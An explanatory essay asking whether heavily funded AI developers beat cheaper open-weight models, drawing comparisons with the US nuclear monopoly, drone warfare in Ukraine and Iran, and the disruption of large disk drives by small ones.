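# Do the best-funded AI systems always win, or can cheap and widely available models overtake them?

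## What counts as winning a technology race?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to offer the most capable systems, and a few American firms spend far more on this than anyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models on specialised chips worth billions of dollars, keep the finished models on their own computers and charge customers for each use. Other developers, several of the strongest of them in China, have fewer chips and publish their finished models for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, a laboratory in Beijing, released its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, this way on 4 November 2026. Whether the companies with more chips beat rivals that give their models away depends partly on what counts as winning, because people who speak of an AI race have several different goals in mind.

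### Training a model and copying one

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates which token should come next. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The result depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

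Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. The developer runs text through the model, compares each predicted token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good and the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. In a second stage, the developer gives the model problems and reinforces whatever led to good answers. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving the earlier Kimi K3 more of this second-stage training across hundreds of fields, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

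Researchers measure compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer per answer. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, so each token takes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would produce about 480 trillion tokens of answers. The developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question.

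Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. The weights are a file, and ITHome reports that this model's is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. The full version would take around twelve and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Anyone who downloads it pays for bandwidth, disks and the machines to run it, but the developer bears the whole expense of finding the right values for its 2.8 trillion weights.

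A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, whether it is open-weight or closed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may download, use and modify. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed partner. Open-weight falls well short of open source in the strict sense. The standard definition of open source requires an account of the training data, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no such account in any of the sixteen notable releases it looked at. Licences can also carry conditions. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

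### The leading models in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the models available to the general public. In November it scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests (benchmarks) into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61 and 60, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models, and Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December, leads the open-weight models made in the United States, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka uses a different index, built for comparisons over time, on which Fable 5.2 has 368 points, Kimi 337 and Ergo 323.

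The table gives the developers' list prices for December. The closed models' prices come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Kimi's price comes from Metro Libre.

| Model | Maker | Access | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | Closed | $4 / $20 |
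| Gemini 4 Neon | Google (US) | Closed | $3 / $15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (US) | Closed | $2 / $10 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba (China) | Closed | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open-weight | $2 / $10, or the user's own hardware |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open-weight | Amazon's cloud, or the user's own hardware |

Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. OpenAI charges as much for GPT-6.2 Sol, its closed model for everyday work, as Moonshot AI charges to run its open-weight Kimi for customers, and Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max costs less than either. Open-weight models also vary widely in cost. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the average cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, only slightly more than Kimi K3.

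A model that is free to download can still need expensive hardware. Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors in its most compressed form and sixteen in its full form, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Kimi is larger still, and ITHome judged that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it. Open-weight models can also come from wealthy developers, as Ergo does from Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world. The cheap rival in the title question may therefore be a download from a smaller laboratory or a discount product from the leader itself.

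### Catching up, being good enough and overtaking

A cheaper system can do well against an expensive one in three ways, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Catching up means reaching the level the leader had reached at some earlier date. When Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which by Raschka's count had been public for 64 days. Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A follower can match the leader's earlier level with every release and still never take the lead.

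A model is good enough if it does a given task to the standard required. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and it became popular although it was not the best model for every purpose. Meinhardt and colleagues write that it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 both open and closed models could do tasks of under roughly eight hours, but only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours. These figures rest on data from METR, a group that tests AI models, and the twelve-hour figure is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A business that needs the job done nine times in ten could use the model only for much shorter tasks.

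How much the leader's extra ability matters depends heavily on the work. Amazon (2026) published scores for thirteen open-weight and closed models, including Ergo. On GDPval, a test of professional work, all thirteen score between 78.7 and 90.8, and Kimi, at 89.0, is ahead of Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, their scores range from 0 to 72.6. Customers whose work resembles GDPval therefore have little reason to pay for a frontier model, but most of the cheaper models are nearly useless for work like the very long tasks.

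Overtaking means being better than the leader's current model, at the same moment and by the same measure. This does happen on single tests, but a win on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model is better in general. In Amazon's figures, Kimi solved 77.9% of the programming problems in DeepSWE, against 75.2% for Fable 5.2. On the very long tasks, though, Kimi scored 13.1% and Fable 72.6%. Kimi also trailed in everyday use. Agent Arena ranks models on how well they serve real users in long working sessions, and ITHome reported that after more than 17,500 sessions Kimi stood first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

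### Four prizes

In July 2025 President Donald Trump declared that America was going to win the AI race. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) objected that nobody had defined the prize or the finish line. There are at least four definitions of winning in use, and cheaper models would have to do something different to meet each one.

The simplest way to win is to have the most capable system. By this standard, cheap models win only if they overtake the best-funded ones, and so far the richest developers have stayed ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Their real lead may be longer than the public scores suggest, since Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a given score with private models well before they release one. But Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count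 five races between the United States and China, and building the most capable system is only one. Two others are to put AI to use in national security and across the economy. The fourth is over whose technology the rest of the world builds on, and the fifth is a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should want to avoid. They judge that the United States has a narrow lead in the first race and a far more precarious position in the other four.

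A second way to win is to have the most users or the most revenue. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its technology. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technological leadership has historically depended less on breakthroughs than on how well a country spreads new technology. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) accordingly recommends that Washington stop preparing for a short race and prepare instead for the long process of spreading the technology.

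To win users and revenue, a cheaper model may only have to be good enough. But the users and the revenue can go to different companies. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen models became the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2025. A download by itself earns Alibaba nothing. The $20 million clause in Kimi's licence looks like an attempt to collect money from companies that make money from a free model.

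In some direct contests between two parties' systems, the reward goes to whoever is better, however small the margin. When two trading firms chase the same price difference, the slightly faster one takes the profit and the other gets nothing, so a model two months behind may be worth very little. In other contests, a system only has to be good enough to pass a threshold. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, but that lag didn't matter here because the attacker only had to be quicker than the update. It would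 matter if the defenders used a stronger model to get their fixes out sooner.

The last prize is control over what others can do, and developers already exercise a modest form of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without some of Fable's safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted may use it for work in cyber security or biomedicine, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Moonshot AI can't restrict who uses Kimi once the weights are released, so it removed cyber security data from the model's training beforehand. Metro Libre reported that the released model solves 81% of the problems on the company's hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

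Strategists call the ambitious form of control a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner can keep it indefinitely and impose terms on everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the idea, including an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI starts to improve very rapidly. On that view, money spent now could settle the race permanently.

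*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system at least as able as people at all kinds of tasks.) The paper concedes that very advanced AI might well overwhelm a country that has only today's models. But it might not overwhelm one whose models are slightly behind, because military strength may still depend mostly on how many weapons, such as drones, a country has. If so, a follower could deny the leader this prize by staying close, without overtaking anyone. The two sides disagree mainly about how much extra ability a lead of a few months will bring. The paper adds that states that feared subjugation would consider sabotage and even armed attack to stop the leader first.

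## What do nuclear weapons and drones show about expensive and cheap technology?

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. No state has come closer to the decisive lead that some strategists expect from AI, so this period gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts and what a country can do with it. Attack drones are far cheaper than nuclear weapons. Some cost about as much as a laptop, and Ukraine, a far poorer country than the United States, makes millions of them a year.

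### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts this to $21.6 billion in 1996 prices and puts the average cost of the first four bombs at $5 billion. In the same prices, the United States spent $64 billion on tanks and about $3.3 trillion on the whole war. Each bomb was very expensive, but the whole project took less than 1% of US war spending.

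About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that made fissile material, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Fissile material is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split when a neutron hits them, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. This reaction sustains itself only above a minimum quantity of material, called the critical mass, so a country with half the material needed for a bomb cannot build one.

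Getting enough fissile material is hard. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, which behaves chemically like the rest. The largest plant at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through a series of porous barriers. Each barrier let through slightly more of the lighter uranium-235. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so the Hanford works in Washington State made it by exposing uranium to neutrons in reactors. The Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once.

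Physicists in many countries understood chain reactions well before 1945. Wellerstein argues that German scientists were not far behind in theory, and that Germany did not come close to building a bomb because it never moved from the laboratory to industrial production. The United States spent nearly three-quarters of its bomb budget on building plants and a quarter on running them. A second bomb therefore cost far less than the first, but any newcomer had to pay for the plants before it could make a bomb.

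### How long the monopoly lasted

MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* dates the first Soviet atomic bomb test to 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Spies helped the Soviet project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team that joined the American project, had offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The security services at Los Alamos read mail and listened to telephone calls, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that they caught no spy there.

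In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, cites estimates that all the spies together saved it about two years. By these estimates, the US monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own plants, because a stolen design is useless without fissile material.

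The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. MiGFlug reports that only weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA forecast mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The monopoly didn't give the United States much control over other countries either. FAS observes that the West did not use those years for risky expansion or a preventive war. But the United States had few bombs for most of the period, so those years are weak evidence of what a longer lead with a larger arsenal might have achieved.

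Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable ones. China has around 620, and North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has perhaps 60, with enough fissile material for at least 30 more. The need for fissile material kept the number of nuclear states small for eighty years, but it did not stop a poor, determined state from getting the bomb.

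### Why a small arsenal deters

*From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?*, an article in a Georgetown University security journal, uses small nuclear arsenals to illustrate diminishing returns: a state that spends ten times as much as its opponent does not get ten times the benefit. North Korea could not win a nuclear war against the United States, but it does not need to be able to win one to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker destroyed 90% of North Korea's 60 warheads on the ground and shot down half of the rest after launch. Three would still land on cities. If the arsenal were ten times as large, thirty would land. That would be far worse, but hardly any war aim is worth the loss of three cities, so the attacker would make the same decision in both cases.

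The argument depends on some warheads surviving. A state that keeps a handful of weapons in known places gets much less protection, because a surprise attack might destroy them all. Nuclear weapons also don't deter every kind of attack. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI. Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. A small arsenal protects a state's survival much better than it protects its outlying territory or its airfields.

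### Does a larger arsenal win disputes?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which stops an opponent from acting, from compellence, which makes an opponent give something up or change a policy. They disagree about whether nuclear weapons help with compellence.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons hardly help states make successful threats. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book, they examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force. Some threats came from several states together, which gave 242 pairs of challenger and target, and in 49 of these the challenger had nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. After adjusting for the stakes, conventional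 strength and past conflicts, the rates were 29% and 41%, a gap too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. They therefore conclude that nuclear weapons do not make threats more effective, but not that they make threats less effective.

They explain this by looking at what states usually demand. A nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it, and using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new alliances against the user. The state making the demand has usually managed for years without what it wants, so its opponent doubts that it would accept these consequences. In 1979 Iran refused to release American embassy hostages despite the enormous American nuclear arsenal, even though the hostages had little value for Iran's security.

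Matthew Kroenig reached a different result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win. He argues that the better-armed state would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one and wait for the other side to back down. The success rates in the table's last row come from his reply to critics, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013).

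| Study | Meaning of success | Stronger nuclear position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Target meets every demand without a fight | 20% (challenger has nuclear weapons) | 32% (challenger has none) |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Same | 16% (only the challenger has them) | 33% (all other threats) |
| Kroenig | State achieves its basic goals in the crisis | 53% (more warheads than the opponent) | 15% (fewer warheads) |

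In Kroenig's data, the superior side won 53% of the time and the inferior side 15%. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the superior side had won only 10 of his 20 crises, no better than a coin toss, but the inferior side's rate is a better comparison because in many crises neither side wins. Their stronger objection is that many of Kroenig's victories went to states that merely kept what they already had. He counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American win, for example, presumably because China did not attack Taiwan, which makes it a case of deterrence.

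Kroenig (2013) in turn criticized their data. In some of their models, weak states make more successful threats than strong ones, which he thinks no plausible theory could explain. Weak states may succeed more often because they rarely make threats unless they expect to succeed. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that this kind of selection has misled both camps. States that expect to lose a crisis stay out of it, so those that remain are well matched, and warhead counts no longer predict who will win. The nuclear balance should matter when a threat takes the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to avoid the crisis. Their earlier working paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time.

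Kroenig's evidence suggests that a larger arsenal gives a state some advantage when it confronts another nuclear state. But even by his count, the state with the larger arsenal failed to get what it wanted in almost half of its crises. The evidence also covers few crises, and *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) doubts that one logic explains every nuclear crisis.

Nuclear states have also lost or failed to win wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew from Vietnam and Afghanistan without achieving its aims, as the Soviet Union had done in Afghanistan. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 but failed to force it out of Cambodia. Russia, with thousands of nuclear warheads, has been fighting Ukraine since February 2022 and has not subdued it, in large part because of cheap drones.

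### Drones in Ukraine

Drones caused more than 70% of battlefield losses on both sides in 2025, according to Ukrainian estimates cited in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025). Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that an operator steers into the target by watching video from an onboard camera. *The U.S. has the world's most advanced military* (Ma, 2026) quotes the former CIA director David Petraeus as saying that Ukraine made 3.5 million drones in 2025. Ukraine plans to build seven million in 2026. The whole American military fielded only 16,000 that year, according to Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*.

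Drones are used in large numbers because they are cheap. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) calculates that one Javelin, the American army's guided anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones. Even if only one drone in ten destroys its target, that is 13 targets for the price of one Javelin. The drones also fly more than four times as far as the missile, and the operator can stay hidden in a trench. Davis cites reports that drones caused half of Russia's losses of the T-90, one of its most modern tanks.

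Davis explains the value of numbers with a formula that Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. When every weapon on each side can fire at the other side, a force's strength is

strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

A force twice as large is four times as strong, because it does twice the damage and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. If two sides spend the same amount and one buys weapons that cost a tenth as much, that side gets ten times as many. Each of the other side's weapons must then be a hundred times as effective to make up for it.

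The formula assumes steady fire, as from guns. Drones and missiles arrive in waves, so for these Davis uses the naval analyst Wayne Hughes's model of missile salvos against ships. A defence that can stop 20 drones at once will stop a whole wave of 20, but every drone beyond that gets through, which means 10 in a wave of 30 and 20 in a wave of 40. A weaker force that can fire a large enough wave first may destroy a stronger one. Davis adds that massing soldiers has become dangerous because large formations now attract so many drones, so armies have to spread out and gather only for the moment of an assault.

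Cheap drones have also reached targets far behind the front. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb, using small drones smuggled into Russia. The targets included long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine estimated that the drones wrecked or disabled $7 billion worth of aircraft (BusinessWorld, 2026). Russia's nuclear arsenal did not prevent the attack, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. By May 2026 Ukraine was hitting Moscow with drones and cruise missiles, and the Kyiv Independent (2026) judged that Ukraine's drone programmes had begun to outperform Russia's at every level.

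### The price of stopping a drone

The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in early 2026 pitted cheap drones against the world's best-funded military. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, see it as evidence of an era of "precise mass", the use of accurate, cheap and increasingly autonomous weapons in very large numbers. Armies used to have to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Cheap satellite navigation, sensors and processors have removed much of that trade-off.

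Iran's main weapon of this kind is the Shahed-136, a drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. It costs between $20,000 and $50,000, and $35,000 is the usual estimate. The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attack cost. For a Patriot, the standard American air-defence missile, Boot gives a price of $3.4 million, so the ratio is

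$3,400,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 97

At Horowitz and Kahn's price of $4 million, the result is 114. The table repeats the calculation for THAAD, a larger American missile, for the Coyote, a cheap American interceptor, and for the small interceptor drones that Ukraine developed against the Shahed. It assumes that each shot hits.

| Interceptor | Cost per shot | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD | $12.7 million | 363 |
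| Patriot | $3.4 million to $4 million | 97 to 114 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | about $1,000 | 0.03 |

Shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot costs the defender about 100 times what the attacker spent, while a Ukrainian interceptor costs one thirty-fifth as much as the Shahed. Even if 34 interceptors missed and the next one hit, the defender would have spent no more than the attacker. Much of the defenders' cost disadvantage in the Gulf therefore came from the weapons they had in stock. Boot writes that the United States had fielded no low-cost drone defences before the war, and that the Gulf states signed agreements with Ukraine to get them.

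The ratio of the missile's price to the drone's leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. A missile is worth firing if the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its price. A $3.4 million Patriot with a 90% chance of a hit is therefore worth firing at a drone that would otherwise do more than about $3.8 million of damage. A radar or a refinery is worth far more than that, so a commander who fires a Patriot at a $35,000 drone may be making the right decision with the weapons available.

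The cost ratio also leaves out the size of each side's budget. Suppose Iran fires 2,000 Shaheds, worth $70 million. Stopping each with one Patriot would cost $6.8 billion at Boot's price, which is less than 1% of what the United States spends on its military in a year. A rich country can afford a terrible ratio for a long time, but it is still limited by how many interceptors manufacturers can make. Lockheed Martin produced 620 of its Patriot interceptors in 2025, Ma reports, and doesn't expect to reach 2,000 a year until 2030. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days of fighting, at missiles as well as drones, which is more than two and a half years of production at Lockheed's 2025 rate.

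Interception also makes drones more expensive for the attacker. Horowitz and Kahn say that defenders in Ukraine can often stop up to 80% of a wave. If they stop 80%, each Shahed that gets through costs the attacker $175,000. Boot says cheap interceptors have helped Ukraine stop more than 90%, which raises the figure to at least $350,000. He also describes a new class of American cruise missiles that cost less than $250,000 each. A cheap drone may therefore have little price advantage over a missile that gets through more often.

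The side with the more expensive weapons did most of the damage in Iran. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month and killed many of the country's leaders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Boot concludes that they still did not get the political result they wanted. The government survived and kept nearly a thousand pounds of enriched uranium, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Drones helped Iran keep fighting and harming a much stronger opponent, which was enough to deny that opponent a clear victory, though not to defeat it. The fissile-material bottleneck still matters, because the air campaign could damage Iran's forces but left the material Iran would need for a bomb unsecured.

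### Have drones revolutionised war?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), published just as the war in Ukraine was beginning, makes the most detailed case against the idea that drones have transformed warfare. It disputes three common claims: that drones favour the attacker because they slip through air defences, that they let weak states match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

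Their own theory is that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s. Modern air defences are likely to shoot down anything they detect, so drones need jamming, good intelligence, careful tactics and skilled crews to survive, just as much as piloted aircraft do. An army that buys drones without this expensive support will lose them to radar-guided missiles and electronic warfare. Troops on the ground can also hide from drones, so skill in ordinary fighting remains valuable.

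They tested the theory on three wars that others had cited as proof of a revolution: the campaign in western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The wars differed in how good each side's air defences, electronic warfare and troops were, which allowed the effects of these factors to be compared with the effect of drones. They found that these factors explained the results better than drones did. They concluded that a great power could offset an enemy's drones by giving its local allies air defences, jamming equipment and trained personnel, and they advised governments not to rebuild their armed forces around drones.

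The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. Air defences stop most Shaheds, and jamming defeated so many small drones that their makers had to find ways around it. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Others carry a module that steers them for the last part of the flight. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* prices one such module at $150 to $620. Calcara and colleagues described this contest of measure and countermeasure, but the countermeasures to jamming turned out to be cheap, and a wave of hundreds of drones can do serious damage even if nine in ten fail.

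Their claim that drones would not narrow the gap between strong and weak states has held up less well. They studied only drones of more than 600 kilograms, which fly for many hours at medium altitude and are easy to see on radar. FPV drones are tiny and cost so little that an army can afford to lose most of them. The article's findings about large drones may still be right, but they cannot be applied to the small ones that Ukraine builds by the million. Ukraine has also had allied money, intelligence and air defences, so its success does not show what a poor country could do alone.

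Events have weakened some of the later sceptics' arguments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argued that even large numbers of small drones could not replace artillery because they could not match its power or volume. Within about a year, on the Ukrainian estimates, drones were causing most of the losses. Other objections still stand. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who points out that drones can't take or hold territory or protect the people who live there. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that drones will dominate for long, because defences against them are improving quickly.

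Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a "revolution" in war. Drones have changed how soldiers move, how they hide and what kills them. But they have not given either side in Ukraine a victory, and Mandle (2025) argues that a weapon has not revolutionised war if it leaves strategic outcomes much as they were. The tactical change matters more than the label when comparing cheap and expensive technology, because a weapon costing about a thousand dollars can now destroy a modern tank, and every army has to plan for that.

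### How fast rich countries copy cheap weapons

American engineers reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed to build LUCAS, a similar one-way attack drone, which went through the Pentagon's purchasing system in 18 months. LUCAS reached American forces in the Middle East in December 2025, more than three years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine on a large scale in the autumn of 2022. American forces then used it in the first attacks on Iran.

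The United States is taking longer to produce drones in large numbers. The Pentagon wants 300,000 by 2027, which is less than a twentieth of what Ukraine planned to build in 2026. Horowitz and Kahn say that the United States spends under 0.5% of its defence budget on precise mass (large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons). A lack of money is not the obstacle. In Horowitz's theory of military innovation, much of the difficulty comes from the changes that a new weapon forces on the organisation using it.

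Rich militaries have adopted ideas from cheap weapons before. In the late nineteenth century, a French school of naval thinkers expected small, fast torpedo boats to make Britain's large warships obsolete. *From Sling and Stone* recounts how navies protected their big ships with nets, quick-firing guns and a new type of small, fast vessel, the destroyer. The rich navies kept their battleships and added the cheap weapon's best features to their fleets. Russia already combines cheap and expensive weapons in Ukraine, sending waves of drones to exhaust the air defences before firing hypersonic missiles. Cheap drones are more useful to a country that can also afford expensive weapons.

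Better onboard AI might increase rich states' advantage. Most drones with AI can follow a target that a human has already picked. *LLM-Powered Drones* describes hypothetical drones that carry a language model, plan their own attacks and work in swarms. Such drones would need information about where the targets are, and the United States and China have far more satellites, aircraft and other sensors to supply it. In 2024 the American military's Maven system drew on 179 live data feeds.

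This forecast concerns weapons that armies do not yet use widely, and it has weak points. Running a large model takes a lot of power. Davis estimates that a small drone carrying one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and a spare battery could run the chip for about ten seconds. Poorer states may also have data that richer ones lack. Ukraine has collected enormous amounts of combat video that its developers use to train models, and satellite images cannot replace footage of real attacks against an enemy that is jamming and hiding.

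### When a threshold matters and when numbers matter

Spending more on nuclear weapons has very different effects from spending more on drones. With nuclear weapons, most of the benefit comes from crossing a threshold. A state needs enough fissile material for a bomb, and then enough warheads to be sure that a few will survive an attack. Getting there is slow and expensive, but the state can then deter an opponent with a hundred times as many warheads. The United States could not stop the Soviet Union from reaching that point, and its larger arsenal has been of limited use in coercing smaller nuclear powers, or even states without the bomb.

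Drones have no such threshold. One FPV drone achieves very little in a war that uses up nine or ten thousand a day. The side that makes more drones and improves them faster has the advantage for as long as it can keep doing so. This helps a poor country only while its richer opponents are slow to build drones. Petraeus says that Ukraine and Russia change their drones' software every week or two and their hardware every two to three weeks, so last year's stockpile may be of little use.

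Drones are also faster to copy than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union needed four years to build one bomb, even with stolen plans. The United States copied the Shahed's design well under two years after purchasing began, and has since had difficulty making enough of them. The poorer side's advantage in a cheap weapon lasts roughly as long as it takes the richer side to reorganise its factories and armed forces. For drones, this has already taken several years.

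## Do the best-funded firms and states usually win other technology races?

Nuclear weapons and drones are famous because their effects were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Business scholars and political scientists have studied the usual result by counting cases or testing a general theory. Few measured spending directly. Most compared established firms with newcomers, or early entrants with late ones, and these categories only partly correspond to rich and poor. An established firm usually has more money than a newcomer, but a late entrant such as IBM can be far richer than the pioneer it displaces.

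### How small disk drives replaced large ones

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the best-known theory of how cheap products beat expensive ones. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) draws on data about every hard disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. Of the seventeen firms that made drives in 1976, all except IBM had failed or sold their drive business by 1995.

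In 1981, minicomputer makers used 8-inch disk drives. A new 5.25-inch drive was worse by the measures that mattered most to them.

| Typical drive in 1981 | 8-inch | 5.25-inch |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |

The smaller drive cost a third less, but each megabyte cost four times as much. Minicomputer makers had no use for it because they wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, more than it held. Seagate and other new firms sold it instead to makers of desktop personal computers, who needed a small, light and affordable drive.

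The small drives then improved faster than anyone's needs grew. Their capacity rose by about 50% a year, while the capacity of a typical minicomputer's drive rose by about 25%. Each year, therefore, the small drive gained on the customer's needs by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, and the time until it was large enough was

years = ln(capacity needed ÷ capacity offered) ÷ ln(1.2)

At these rates, a customer who needed 20 megabytes in 1981 would have found a 5.25-inch drive large enough after about four years, and one who needed 60 megabytes after about ten. The least demanding customers switch first, and the small drive can win each later group once it is good enough for them, even if the best large drive is still better.

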